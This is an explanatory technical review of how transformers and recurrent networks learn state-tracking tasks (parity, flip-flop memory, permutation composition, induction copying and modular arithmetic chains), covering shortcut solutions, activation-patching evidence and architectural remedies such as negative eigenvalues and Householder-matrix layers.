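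Whether TC⁰ equals NC¹ is still open in early December 2026, and the latest advance on circuits does not help settle the question. According to fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed a new lower bound in an OpenAI preprint of November 24. The bound says that a general Boolean circuit needs at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive a, to tell whether a list of n items contains a duplicate. Earlier bounds for comparable problems had been linear. But TC⁰ and NC¹ both allow any polynomial number of gates, so a bound slightly above linear can't separate them. A circuit of fixed depth can also find duplicates by comparing all pairs at once.

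### What training finds

To see whether training can find such solutions, Liu and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 automata. These included counters modulo 2 to 8, dials with a reverse input, rearrangements of four and five objects, corridors of four and nine squares, and a machine that tracks two types of brackets nested up to four deep. Each string had 100 symbols, in most cases drawn uniformly at random, and the networks received feedback on the state at every position. Training always used new strings, at most about a million out of more than 10^30 possible ones, so memorising whole strings could not help.

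For every automaton, the best of 20 runs reached over 99% in-distribution accuracy. The networks had at most 16 layers to simulate 100 transitions, so the successful ones must have used a computational shortcut. Machines in which the order of the inputs matters tended to need more layers, as the theory suggests. Success on rearrangements of five objects is consistent with the barrier, because the barrier concerns growth with T and these strings all had the same length.

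The best of 20 runs shows what training can find, but it isn't the typical result. Many runs were unstable, with accuracy that fluctuated, fell for a time, or decayed after training had apparently succeeded. Longer strings worked for most of the automata, but training on them became so unstable and took so much computation that Liu and colleagues kept to 100 symbols for their main results.

Liu and colleagues did not claim that the trained networks use the constructions from the proofs. They could interpret only a few simple models. In one, trained on corridors, a first-layer head spread its attention evenly over the past, as a running total requires, and fourth-layer heads picked out contacts with the left or right wall. These patterns match the two-layer solution well, but attention maps alone can't establish that the network computes its answers this way.

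When the training data gave only one fact about each state, such as whether the walker was at a wall or which object came first in the order, the best transformers still reached 99.6% or more. Leaving out feedback at random positions hurt performance more. On rearrangements of five objects, transformers could fail to learn a good solution when most of the states were missing from the training data. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is a type of recurrent network, did well throughout. It reads one symbol at a time and updates its memory with the same parameters at each step, so its structure already matches repeated application of δ. A transformer has to learn to combine many transitions at once, which presumably requires more frequent feedback.

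### How a correct method for parity fails

High accuracy on random strings hides a weakness in the parity method. In training, each symbol is a one with probability one half, so the count of ones in a 100-symbol string lies between 40 and 60 in about 96% of strings. It reaches 80 in fewer than one in a billion.

Converting the count to odd or even requires an output that alternates with each additional 1. An ordinary feed-forward network builds this zigzag out of straight pieces, with a new bend for each count, so nothing makes the zigzag continue to counts that were absent from training. In the constructions for solvable automata, this conversion is also the only part that needs more separate parameters as T grows. A periodic activation function, such as the sine, would remove the problem in theory, because the same pattern would continue to any count.

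Liu and colleagues also tested the trained networks on strings with different shares of ones. Accuracy fell as the share moved away from one half, consistent with the errors they found at rare counts, while an LSTM stayed at 100%.

The network fails on strings with few ones even though training includes low counts. For example, ten ones are common after 20 symbols. The failure is probably because evenly spread attention gives an average rather than a sum, so the network has to combine that average with the position to recover the count, and training almost never includes the combination of ten ones and 100 symbols.

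The intended chain has no such gap, because both values of its single bit occur often, whatever the share of ones. The count can take 101 values, and random training strings cover them very unevenly. This uneven coverage turns a correct computational shortcut into a statistical one. It can even cause occasional mistakes on ordinary test strings, because some of them have unusual counts.

This differs from LEGO, where counting minus signs was the wrong procedure for some valid problems and more training on unbroken chains could not have fixed it. For parity, the procedure is correct, and training on enough strings with unusual counts would in principle complete it up to any chosen length.

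### Shifted positions and written steps

Longer strings have higher counts and include positions the network has never used. The transformer's accuracy dropped sharply beyond the training length on both parity and the bracket task, while the LSTM's remained perfect.

To deal with the new positions, Liu and colleagues shifted the numbering at random during training. A string might start at position 1 or position 60, and the training strings together covered every position in the test. Accuracy on longer strings improved but was still not perfect, and removing the position vectors altogether had a similar effect. New positions therefore explain only part of the failure. The rest is what we would expect if the network is counting ones, because shifting a string doesn't change how many it contains.

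The successful method had the network write out the state after each symbol and biased its attention towards recent tokens. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the written steps are odd, odd, even, odd. The network can then work out each new state from only the previous state and the new symbol. It could still ignore what it has written and count the whole string again, but the bias discourages this by lowering the attention scores of distant tokens. Liu and colleagues took the idea for the bias from an earlier method that subtracts from each score an amount proportional to the distance between the two positions.

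With both changes, the transformer had perfect accuracy on parity and brackets, at every share of ones tested and on longer strings. The remedy works by replacing the shortcut with T transitions made one after another, as in an LSTM, so it loses the speed that made the shallow solution attractive. It also requires that the designers know the right intermediate states and that each next state depend only on recent information. A bias towards nearby tokens could hurt performance on a problem like LEGO, where the next relevant clause may be anywhere.

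### Remembering a single bit

Parity tests the counter, while *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studies the memory unit. The memory unit seems well suited to a transformer, since attention is designed to retrieve information from earlier in a text.

Their strings alternate between instructions and bits. The instruction w stores the bit that follows it, i means the next bit should be ignored, and r is followed by the stored bit. In w 1 i 0 i 0 r 1 w 0 r 0, the bit after each r matches the bit after the most recent w. Every string starts with a write, ends with a read and has 512 symbols, half of them instructions. The networks had to get the bits after r right, and Liu and colleagues counted any accuracy below 100% as a failure. This strict standard makes sense because rare errors add up over longer computations. If a computation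 uses 1,000 such reads and each fails independently once in 1,000 times, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

In the training strings, 10% of the instructions were writes, 10% were reads and 80% were ignores, apart from the fixed first and last ones. Liu and colleagues tested the networks on sparse strings, with 98% ignores, and on dense strings, with 10% ignores. A sparse string contains three or four writes on average, so the one the network must recall is often more than a hundred symbols back. A dense string contains about 115 writes, so the one it must recall is usually close but has to be distinguished from many others. The training distribution can produce both types of string, but does so extremely rarely.

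The main transformer had six layers and 19 million parameters, although two layers are enough to solve the task exactly. Transformers could look perfect on new strings similar to the training strings and still make scattered errors on both sparse and dense strings. The error rate varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random starting point, and even within a single run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth as much data made no errors in any of 100 runs.

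The trained networks made errors on both sparse and dense strings, but did better than guessing at long distances. A transformer that looked only at the last few symbols would also fail on sparse strings, but it would do well on dense ones and no better than guessing at long distances. Liu and colleagues propose two other causes, which may occur together. The first, which fits the errors on sparse strings, is that the softmax can spread attention too thinly. If the right position has a score 6 above all the others, it gets about 89% of the weight among 50 positions but only 45% among 500. The second, which fits the errors on dense strings, is that the network has difficulty choosing the latest of several writes. In a simplified one-layer model, Liu and colleagues showed that even attention focused on a single position can settle on the wrong write unless the parameters satisfy an exact condition.

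Liu and colleagues tried to correct thin attention by adding a training penalty for spreading the weights out. One version penalises their entropy, −Σ α log α, which is zero when a single position has all the weight and largest when every position has the same weight. The penalty and dropout were the two most effective changes for sparse strings. Dropout randomly blanks out part of the network's input vectors during training, here at a rate of one half. Some settings cut the errors by a factor of ten or more, but none removed them reliably. Thin attention was not the whole problem, since networks with sharpened attention could still put all their weight on the wrong write, for example the first one in the string.

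For dense strings, position vectors that stayed fixed during training helped most. Bigger networks, longer training and more strings of the original type also reduced errors, but much less than better-chosen data did. Changes that improved accuracy on sparse strings could reduce it on dense ones. Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers and found it extremely hard to improve accuracy on both at once without changing the training distribution.

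Liu and colleagues also gave the task, phrased in ordinary language, to pretrained language models with around 10 billion parameters. Given a few examples, these models could follow the instructions, but they too made rare errors, which were more likely in longer texts. The researchers suspect that such recall errors explain some of the factual mistakes language models make about a text they are given. They did not test this, and the models they used date from 2023.

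Training on rare strings worked best by a wide margin. When Liu and colleagues mixed strings with 10%, 90% and 98% ignores in equal parts, the same six-layer transformer made far fewer errors on all three types. They detected no errors in 6 of 25 runs, but at least one in each of the other 19, so their conclusion that such data "work perfectly" is a little generous. The mixture also makes the sparse and dense tests in-distribution. It fills known gaps, so the results are little evidence of how the network would do on strings that are rare in some other way.

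## Composing permutations: a full algorithm and a parity-assisted one

State tracking means working out the state of a system from a list of changes to it. In parity, the simplest case, the order of the inputs doesn't matter, but order does matter when the changes rearrange objects. Take three objects in the order A B C and four moves: swap the first two, swap the last two, move the first object to the end, and swap the first two again. The order becomes B A C, then B C A, then C A B and finally A C B. Making the first two moves in the opposite order would change the final order to B A C.

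Each move is a permutation, and composing a list of permutations means finding the single permutation that has the same effect as the whole list. Three objects have 6 permutations, which form the group S₃, and five objects have 120, which form S₅. In theory, a fixed number of layers is enough to compose any number of permutations in S₃, but probably not in S₅, which is not a solvable group.

Any permutation can be built from swaps of two objects. The number of swaps can vary, but for a given permutation it is always odd or always even, which is called the permutation's parity. Moving the first of three objects to the end takes two swaps, so the four moves above take 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5 swaps and the result is odd. That leaves B A C, A C B and C B A as possible answers. With five objects, knowing the parity leaves 60 of the 120 orders. Counting the odd permutations in the list is enough to find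 the parity, but choosing among the remaining orders requires composing the permutations.

### Two mechanisms in trained models

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on a million sequences of 100 permutations, with 10% held back for analysis. The models had to give the order of the objects after each permutation. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on ordinary text. Others used larger Pythia models, models from the GPT-2 family, or random starting parameters.

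Every model the researchers analysed in detail matched one of two procedures. They found no evidence that any model applied the permutations one at a time in successive layers, and they did not find the fixed-depth method that exists for three objects.

The associative algorithm merges neighbouring permutations, just as a network can merge moves along a corridor. After l layers, position t contains the product of the latest 2^l permutations:

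h(t, l) = a(t − 2^l + 1) · … · a(t)

In the example, the first two moves merge into "move the first object to the end" and the last two into "swap the first and third objects". Merging these two results gives A C B.

In the parity-associative algorithm, early layers find the parity of every intermediate state at once by counting the odd permutations up to each position. Later layers merge the remaining information in the same doubling pattern. For the four moves, parity narrows the answer to three orders, and merging the remaining information gives A C B.

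The parity stage needs few layers, however long the sequence. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2026) proves that a transformer can compute parity with two layers but not with one. This does not contradict the one-layer construction by Liu and colleagues, because the feed-forward network in that construction grows with the length of the sequence.

### Telling them apart by patching

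To distinguish the two algorithms, Li and colleagues ran each model on a clean sequence and on a corrupted one that differed only in its first permutation. They then copied the clean activations for the first t positions into the corrupted run, at one layer at a time, and measured how far the prediction moved back towards the clean answer:

restoration = (D(patched) − D(corrupted)) / (D(clean) − D(corrupted))

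D is the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. A restoration of 1 means the copied activations fully restored the clean answer, and 0 means they had no effect.

In the associative algorithm, information about the first permutation moves right as the network merges longer stretches. After three rounds of merging in a sequence of 64, this information reaches the answer through position 8, which holds the product of permutations 1 to 8. Copying only the first seven positions at that layer therefore restores nothing. One layer later, the copied stretch has to extend to position 16.

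The parity-associative algorithm should give the same pattern if the clean and corrupted answers have the same parity, because the two runs then differ only in the information that the network merges. If the parities differ, the pattern changes, because copying activations into earlier positions can't correct the corrupted sequence's parity once the last position has received it. The patched network has the wrong parity but the right remaining information, so its prediction moves only part of the way toward the clean answer.

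| Algorithm | Patching, same parity | Patching, opposite parity | Parity probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | Required stretch doubles with each layer | Same doubling pattern | No early success |
| Parity-associative | Required stretch doubles with each layer | After the early layers, full restoration requires copying every position | Accurate from an early layer |

The trained models fell into these two groups. In parity-associative models, patching located the parity computation at around layers 3 to 5. When the researchers patched later layers of these models, the wrong predictions had the wrong parity, as the account predicts. Averaging the two types of input would have hidden the difference, leaving only a hard-to-interpret region of partial restoration.

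Probing separated the models into the same two groups. In both, the length of sequence for which a probe could read the final state grew exponentially with layer depth. In parity-associative models trained on S₃, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct state a probability of one third, as expected if the parity is known and the three states that share it are equally likely. In associative models, a linear probe could read the parity only at the last layer or not at all. The state still determines the parity, but these models don't represent it in a simple, separate form.

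Attention maps suggest a plausible way for the network to count, since some early heads in parity-associative models attended mainly to odd permutations. For S₃, the clearest of these heads gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. No head in an associative model did so at more than about 3% of lengths.

Li and colleagues describe these patterns as necessary but not sufficient signs of each algorithm. Patching shows which positions matter at each layer, but a network could pass information through the same positions and combine it by a different rule. The evidence is therefore stronger for doubling than for exact composition at every merge.

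### How well the mechanisms generalise

Both types of model were nearly perfect up to a certain length, usually close to the training length, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. In associative models, accuracy on the parity and on the full state fell below 98% at the same length. Parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they had begun to get the state wrong. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences and learned faster.

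The difference was clearest when the researchers lengthened the training sequences in stages, from 10 permutations to 25, 50 and 100. After the stage with 25, all five GPT-2 models were perfect at that length, so their accuracy there did not distinguish them. But the two that ended up with the associative algorithm could already handle 50 permutations, while the three that became parity-associative could not.

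Neither mechanism extrapolated to longer sequences without limit. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports a related weakness on S₅, where transformers seemed to learn largely separate solutions for different sequence lengths.

### What decides which mechanism a model learns

The order of the training data alone could change which mechanism a model learned. Architecture and starting parameters had more influence than model size. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two mechanisms, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they started from random parameters.

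Li and colleagues also steered models towards the parity-associative algorithm by first training them to predict only whether each state was odd or even, then switching them to the full S₃ task. This worked even for pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn the associative algorithm.

To steer models toward the associative algorithm instead, they generated "documents" of 100 symbols, using the six permutations of S₃ as the vocabulary. Each document mixed four topics, and each topic favoured certain symbols. Randomly initialised models first learned to predict the next symbol in these documents, then trained on composition, and always learned the associative algorithm. A second set of topics had the same effect. Documents of uniformly random symbols did not change the proportion of models that learned each algorithm.

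The topic documents contain no compositions, so they can't have taught the algorithm directly. They must have changed the network's starting point in a way that favoured the algorithm, much as the ready-made attention heads did in LEGO, but it is unclear exactly what changed. The parity task's effect is easier to explain, since the task rewards a network for building the counting stage before the other stages are useful.

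A theoretical result may explain why models often learn parity first. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves that simple two-layer networks learn to compose elements of a group one mathematical component at a time, in an order that depends on how the input encodes the elements. For permutations, parity is one of these components, so an encoding that makes it prominent could lead a network to learn it early. These networks are much simpler than transformers, and nobody has shown that the result explains which of the two mechanisms a transformer learns.

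### Is the parity-associative algorithm a shortcut?

Li and colleagues call parity a heuristic, and the models that rely on it generalise less well. The parity stage is not a statistical shortcut, however, because counting odd permutations gives the right parity on every valid sequence. Counting minus signs in LEGO, by contrast, gives wrong values on some valid problems. Both algorithms are shortcuts in the computational sense, because they replace 100 consecutive steps with a few rounds of merging.

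The weak point is merging the remaining information. Parity accuracy holds up beyond the length at which state accuracy fails, and different models represent the remaining information differently. One plausible reason is that this information can't be composed without parity. An odd permutation of three objects reverses the direction of the rotations around it, like the "reverse" input on the dial in the previous section, so each merge depends on the parities of the stretches involved. If a network learns these combinations only for familiar cases, a correct method can behave like a statistical shortcut on longer sequences, as it did with unusual counts of ones.

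Networks with too few layers can learn the parity stage without the rest. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer transformers on S₅, with feedback after every permutation. On sequences of 128, all eight runs learned the parity of the answer and guessed among the 60 permutations with that parity. Their accuracy was about 1 in 60, compared with 1 in 120 for blind guessing. Learning parity alone therefore doesn't produce the misleadingly high accuracy that makes statistical shortcuts a problem.

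He and colleagues also used A₅, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects, where parity gives no help. Networks with two layers accurately tracked up to about 8 permutations, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight about 110. The eight-layer figure may be an underestimate, since the longest sequences in this comparison had only 128 permutations.

S₅ networks that received feedback only on the final answer failed to learn parity for sequences of 16 to 64 permutations, even after 120,000 training steps. Even a short computation can be hard to learn without feedback on its intermediate results.

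### Recurrent layers and negative eigenvalues

Recurrent networks such as LSTMs update a stored state after every token, so longer inputs need no extra layers, but these updates are hard to run in parallel during training. Linear recurrent layers are a compromise. They update the state H with a matrix A that depends on the current token x(t), and add a term B:

H(t) = A(x(t)) · H(t−1) + B(x(t))

Because the update is linear, hardware can merge the matrices for neighbouring tokens in parallel. This merging is built into the architecture, whereas a transformer would have to learn it.

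The matrices such a layer allows determine what it can track. For parity, its state can be a single number that starts at 1, with B set to zero. Each 1 in the input multiplies the state by −1 and each 0 multiplies it by 1, so the sign gives the parity. Popular linear layers such as Mamba and DeltaNet originally restricted the corresponding multipliers to values between 0 and 1. On a long run of 1s, their state settles towards a fixed value, and odd and even counts become indistinguishable at finite precision.

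Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved that this problem affects general matrices too. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a direction, and at least one must be negative or complex for a layer to solve parity at every length. They extended the permitted range to between −1 and 1 without adding computation. Mamba and DeltaNet, trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, then improved from chance to perfect accuracy on strings of 40 to 256, while the transformer they tested stayed near chance.

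Negative numbers alone can't track permutations, since multiplying numbers gives the same result in any order. DeltaNet uses matrices of a richer type, known as generalised Householder matrices:

A = I − β k kᵀ

In the matrix I − βkkᵀ, I is the identity matrix, k is a unit vector and β sets the strength of the update. At β = 1, the matrix erases the state's component along k. At β = 2, it reverses that component, which reflects the state. For example, with β = 2 and k = (1/√2, −1/√2, 0), the matrix swaps the first two entries, turning (x₁, x₂, x₃) into (x₂, x₁, x₃). The original DeltaNet kept β below 1, which ruled out reflections.

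When Grazzi and colleagues gave the networks only swaps among five objects, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task fully. With the original range, even five layers generalised only slightly beyond the training length. But when any permutation could occur, none of the networks handled sequences of 30 permutations without errors.

### Several reflections per token

A permutation of five objects can require four swaps, so one reflection per token is not enough for a single layer. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) lets the layer apply several Householder matrices per token. Trained on sequences of up to 128 permutations and tested on up to 512, a single layer extrapolated reliably with two matrices per token on S₃ and four on S₅. The running time grows in proportion to the number of matrices.

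Two matrices were enough for S₄ and A₅, although counting swaps suggests that more would be needed. Two are enough because these groups have the same structure as the rotations of a cube and a dodecahedron, and each rotation can be made from two reflections. In a model trained on S₄, Siems and colleagues found a head that used two near-exact reflections, with vectors k lying almost entirely in three dimensions, so the network had apparently learned the geometric representation without being shown it.

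Adding layers to a network with one reflection per token helped less. The researchers proved that two such layers can solve S₃ if the first computes parities and the second uses them to choose its reflections. Training did not reliably find this parity-assisted solution. Two-layer networks did poorly, and three layers were necessary.

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to a form closer to language modelling. The researchers turned S₅ problems into Python sessions in which commands rearrange variables and occasional print statements reveal part of the state. DeltaNet with the wider range learned to track the variables and extrapolated to longer sessions in all five runs, while a transformer of the same size failed to learn the task. The researchers then reduced β in one head at a time in the twelfth layer. Accuracy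 fell only when they changed the head whose β was consistently near 2, which is good causal evidence that the network relied on its reflections.

Results on full permutations still vary widely between recurrent designs. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) introduces a layer that, when trained at length 128 and tested at 512, beat its closest competitors on S₃, S₄, A₅ and S₅. It led by only 1.3 percentage points on S₅, where all the models compared had low accuracy. Other designs do much better on A₅. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) treats that task as essentially solved by linear recurrent networks with suitably structured matrices.

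Some newer layers use rotations instead. The proof in *Mamba-3* (2026) relies on its rotations giving the same result in any order. They can therefore count in cycles but can't represent the order of permutations by themselves. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) adds order-sensitive updates and suggests that the original rotations may make extrapolation harder.

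A transformer can also become recurrent by feeding internal results back into itself. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes such a model. With sequential training, it solved every S₅ length in its training range. A version that learned from an ordinary transformer of the same size solved sequences of up to 12 permutations and half of the 16-permutation sequences. Its teacher, with eight times the training budget, was at chance on sequences longer than 8.

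### Position encodings that depend on the data

Another approach keeps attention but changes how it represents position. The common method, rotary position encoding, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends only on the distance between two tokens. *PaTH Attention* (2025) replaces these fixed rotations with a product of Householder-like matrices, one for each token along the way. The attention weight from position i to an earlier position j is proportional to

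exp( k(j)ᵀ · H(j+1) · … · H(i) · q(i) )

where q and k are the usual query and key, and each H depends on the token at its position. A single score can therefore reflect the combined effect of all the permutations between two positions, whereas an ordinary score compares only the two endpoints. One layer with two heads can in theory solve a problem as hard as composing permutations of five objects, which ordinary attention of fixed depth probably cannot.

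The method needed fewer layers than competing methods to reach 90% accuracy on an A₅ task that involves deciding whether a sequence returns the objects to their original order. It also nearly solved the flip-flop task from the previous section. With one layer and two heads, its error rate on sparse strings was 0.0001%, compared with 40.3% for rotary encoding.

With this method, rounding at low precision can push an eigenvalue outside the stable range and make training diverge, so the designers had to keep β below 2. But a Householder matrix is an exact reflection when β equals 2, so stability and exact tracking conflict over long sequences.

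All these tests have a fixed set of objects and fully visible moves. Real programs and texts introduce new variables and characters, and some changes depend on information that the reader doesn't have. Siems and colleagues modelled this missing information with programs that swap variables at random and later reveal part of the result. A network then has to track the probabilities of several possible states. They showed that the natural way for a linear recurrent layer to do this makes the stored values shrink exponentially on some sequences, because the layer can't rescale them after each step as a non-linear network can.

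## Position and order: copying a token and shuffled arithmetic

In the permutation tasks, the moves appear in the order the network has to apply them. In many other problems, the network has to find the useful information, which can be anywhere in the input. If the training data always put it in the same place, a network can learn the place without learning what to look for. Varying the place prevents this in a task where the network copies a single token, but in a task with chains of additions and subtractions it led networks to a different shortcut.

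### Copying the token after a trigger

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a task with only one step. Every sequence contains a trigger token twice. The network reads up to the second trigger and must output the token that came after the first. If `!` is the trigger, the right answer for `k m f ! q b d h !` is `q`.

A network can solve this by finding the earlier ! and copying the token after it. Researchers call an attention head that does this an induction head. It works wherever the earlier ! is. Language models use such heads to continue patterns from earlier in a text.

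The training sequences also allow a second method, because the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. In the example, both gaps are three tokens long. With a gap of ℓ, the answer is at position ℓ + 2 and the second trigger is at position 2ℓ + 3, so the answer is the middle token of the sequence. The network can therefore learn to copy the token at position 5 whenever the sequence ends at position 9, without comparing any tokens.

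This positional shortcut is statistical. The sequence k ! q m f b d h ! still ends at position 9 and the right answer is still q, but position 5 now holds f.

### The max-sum ratio

Varying the gap from one training sequence to the next can discourage the shortcut. It isn't obvious that this should help, because a network that uses the halfway rule still makes no errors on the training data as long as the two gaps within each sequence are equal.

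Kawata and colleagues proved that variation can work anyway. They measure variety with the max-sum ratio. If q(ℓ) is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ, the ratio is

R = max over ℓ of [ q(ℓ)/ℓ ] / sum over ℓ of [ q(ℓ)/ℓ ]

If the gap is always 10, the maximum and the sum are both 1/10, so R = 1, the highest possible value. If the gaps from 10 to 19 are equally common, their equal shares cancel out:

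R = (1/10) / (1/10 + 1/11 + … + 1/19) ≈ 0.100 / 0.719 ≈ 0.14

Ten equally common gaps from 1 to 10 give a ratio of about 0.34, because dividing by ℓ gives short gaps more weight.

In the simplified setting of the proof, a network generalises to every placement of the triggers if R is below one threshold, and fails on some placements if R is above another. Both thresholds are of order 1/N, where N is the number of different tokens that can serve as triggers. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so it doesn't show whether a ratio of 0.14 is low enough for, say, five triggers. It does imply that data with more possible triggers need more varied gaps.

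### How the two methods compete

The trained network's attention weights contain both methods as separate terms, and the stronger one decides the answer. The positional term links places, so that a trigger at position 9 attends to position 5. The other term links tokens, so that a trigger attends to whatever follows an earlier copy of itself. Leaving out a common factor, their strengths are:

positional link for gap ℓ: q(ℓ) / (2ℓ + 3)

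token link for one trigger: (1/N) × sum over ℓ of [ q(ℓ) / (2ℓ + 3) ]

The division by the sequence length, 2ℓ + 3, arises because attention starts out evenly spread. In a longer sequence, the correct token gets a smaller share of attention and so contributes less to the first update.

A sequence strengthens the link from position 23 to position 12 only if its gap is 10, but it strengthens the token link for its trigger whatever the gap. Varying the gap therefore spreads the positional signal over many weak links without dividing the token signal. Adding triggers divides the token signal instead, because each trigger needs its own token link while all triggers strengthen the same positional links. The ratio of the strongest positional link to the token link is roughly N × R, so the token link becomes the stronger of the two when R falls below about 1/N.

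Short gaps weigh so heavily that widening the range of gaps lowers the ratio R only slowly if the shortest gap is 1. If all gaps are equally common, getting R below 0.1 takes more than 12,000 different gaps when the shortest is 1, but only 17 when the shortest is 10.

However, longer sequences need more compute, because the compute for attention grows with the square of the length. Kawata and colleagues calculated which mixture needs the least compute while keeping R at or below 1/N. It uses gaps from 1 to N, with shares proportional to the gap, so for four triggers the shares are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. This result is more useful as a rough guide to the mix of gaps than as a set of exact proportions, because the calculation sets the unknown constant to one and the proof of the threshold assumes gaps of at least four.

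### Testing the theory on trained networks

To test the theory, Kawata and colleagues trained one-layer networks on 8,192 sequences, with gaps drawn from various ranges between 3 and 15. They then tested the networks on sequences in which the first trigger had moved but the total length stayed within the training range. Accuracy on these sequences tended to rise as the range of gaps widened, and the networks needed a wider range when there were more triggers.

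The wrong answers are good evidence that the networks used positions. When the range was narrow, the networks often gave the token halfway through the sequence. They also sometimes copied from the answer's place in the shortest training sequences, which is the place with the strongest positional link.

The theory greatly simplifies training. The network has one layer and starts with all its weights at zero. Training consists of one large gradient step on the value weights and then one on the combined query and key weights. Each token's vector also includes the identity of the token before it, which an ordinary transformer would need an earlier layer to supply.

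A more realistic experiment dropped most of these simplifications. It used a three-layer network with no built-in information about the previous token, and trained all the parameters together in the standard way. There was one trigger and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. Some sequences were up to 83 tokens long, whereas the proof assumes sequences much shorter than the vocabulary. More varied gaps again improved accuracy on moved triggers and reduced positional errors, though more gradually than in the one-layer network. The effect therefore goes in the same direction well outside the theory's assumptions, even if the theory can't predict exactly when a realistic network will switch.

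In both sets of experiments, each absolute position had its own vector. Many current models use relative encodings instead, and Kawata and colleagues leave open which positional shortcuts can arise with those.

### Arithmetic with the premises in order

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues studied how order affects longer chains. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from random parameters on problems such as a = 1 + 2; b = 3 − a; c = b + 5, where the network must give the value of c without writing out any steps. The first assignment, or premise, adds or subtracts two numbers, and each later premise combines the previous variable with a new number. The arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 counts, so guessing is right about 4% of the time.

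The training problems had one to five steps. They included every possible one-step problem and 25,000 templates for each length from two to five steps, and each template appeared with two sets of variable names. Lin and colleagues found that with only one set, the network had trouble even with its training templates when those names changed. They also removed test problems that shared their earlier calculations with a training problem, so that the network couldn't rely on memorised intermediate results.

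When the premises always appeared in the order of computation, the network reached 100% in-distribution accuracy. It also generalized to chains longer than those in training, with 99% accuracy on six steps and nearly 90% on seven.

Activation patching suggests that the network computed the values one after another. When Lin and colleagues changed the first number in a problem, the activations that affected the answer were mostly at the end of each premise, and in deeper layers for later premises. Step-by-step computation would produce this diagonal pattern. If the network had merged distant steps in pairs, as the permutation models did, the effect should have moved in jumps that doubled in size.

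Another patching experiment changed the numbers in a problem but kept an intermediate result. For example, a = 4 + 6; d = a + 5 and a = 4 + 1; d = a + 10 both give d = 15. Copying activations from after the calculation of d had little effect when both problems had the same d, and more when d differed. The later activations therefore seem to carry the value of d and not the numbers that produced it.

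Lin and colleagues also limited how far back each token could attend. A premise takes six tokens, and with a window of six the network could no longer solve five-step problems. Accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached into the previous premise. All of these windows were at most ten tokens long, so the last token couldn't have attended directly to all the numbers.

Even so, the network may have been using a positional shortcut. Each premise uses the variable that the previous premise defined, so the network never needs to read the variable's name. It can take the latest result and apply the next operation. This rule works for every problem whose premises are in computing order, including longer ones, but would fail if the order changed.

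### Shuffled premises and subtracted variables

Lin and colleagues next trained the same kind of network on up to five premise orders per template, which raised the number of training problems from about 200,000 to 850,000. The network still solved all two-step problems, but its accuracy on randomly ordered premises fell to 83% for three steps, 53% for four and 37% for five. Putting the test premises back in computing order helped only slightly, raising five-step accuracy to 43%.

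The errors depended much more on one feature of the problems, which was whether they subtracted a variable. Take this chain:

m = 16 − 5; z = 11 − m; b = z + 22

Following the steps gives m = 11, z = 0 and b = 22. Lin and colleagues propose that the network instead joins the visible numbers, each with the sign in front of it:

16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44, which is 21 modulo 23

The result is wrong because subtracting m reverses the signs of the numbers in it, so the correct sum is −16 + 5 + 11 + 22 = 22. If the second premise had been z = m − 11, no signs would have changed, and joining the numbers would have given the right answer, 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22.

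Chaining the numbers therefore gives the correct answer when no premise subtracts a variable, and on those problems it is only a computational shortcut. When a premise does subtract a variable, chaining is a statistical shortcut that fails. Chaining also explains why premise order mattered so little at test time, since a sum is the same in any order.

The accuracies fit this account well for long chains. On randomly ordered five-step problems, the network got 90% right when no variable was subtracted, 9% when one was, and 2 or 3% when two or more were. The network trained on steps in computing order did almost equally well on seven-step problems however many variables they subtracted, so subtracting a variable isn't too hard in itself.

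A lack of layers is also an unlikely explanation. By Tian and colleagues' calculation, 12 layers are enough to follow at least 2,047 links in one pass, whatever the order of the premises. The calculation doesn't include the arithmetic, but it leaves a very large margin for five steps. It also implies that computing order is the worst order for combining links, so it doesn't explain why shuffling would hurt performance.

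### How far number-chaining explains the errors

Chaining alone doesn't fully explain the network's accuracy on short problems. About a quarter of the premises after the first subtract a variable, so chaining alone would get about 76% of two-step problems right, including lucky guesses, and 58% of three-step problems. The network got 100% and 83%, so it must have had some way of handling a subtracted variable when the chain was short.

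Larger networks with more training data are harder still to explain by chaining alone. In Lin and colleagues' further experiments, accuracy on randomly ordered five-step problems was as follows:

| Network and training data | No variable subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer GPT-2, random start | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| 24-layer GPT-2, pretrained on text | 100% | 90% | 83% | 35% | 8% |
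| Same, with 50,000 templates per length | 100% | 97% | 92% | 70% | 26% |
| Same, with 500,000 five-step templates | 100% | 100% | 95% | 81% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, pretrained | 100% | 89% | 81% | 74% | 61% |

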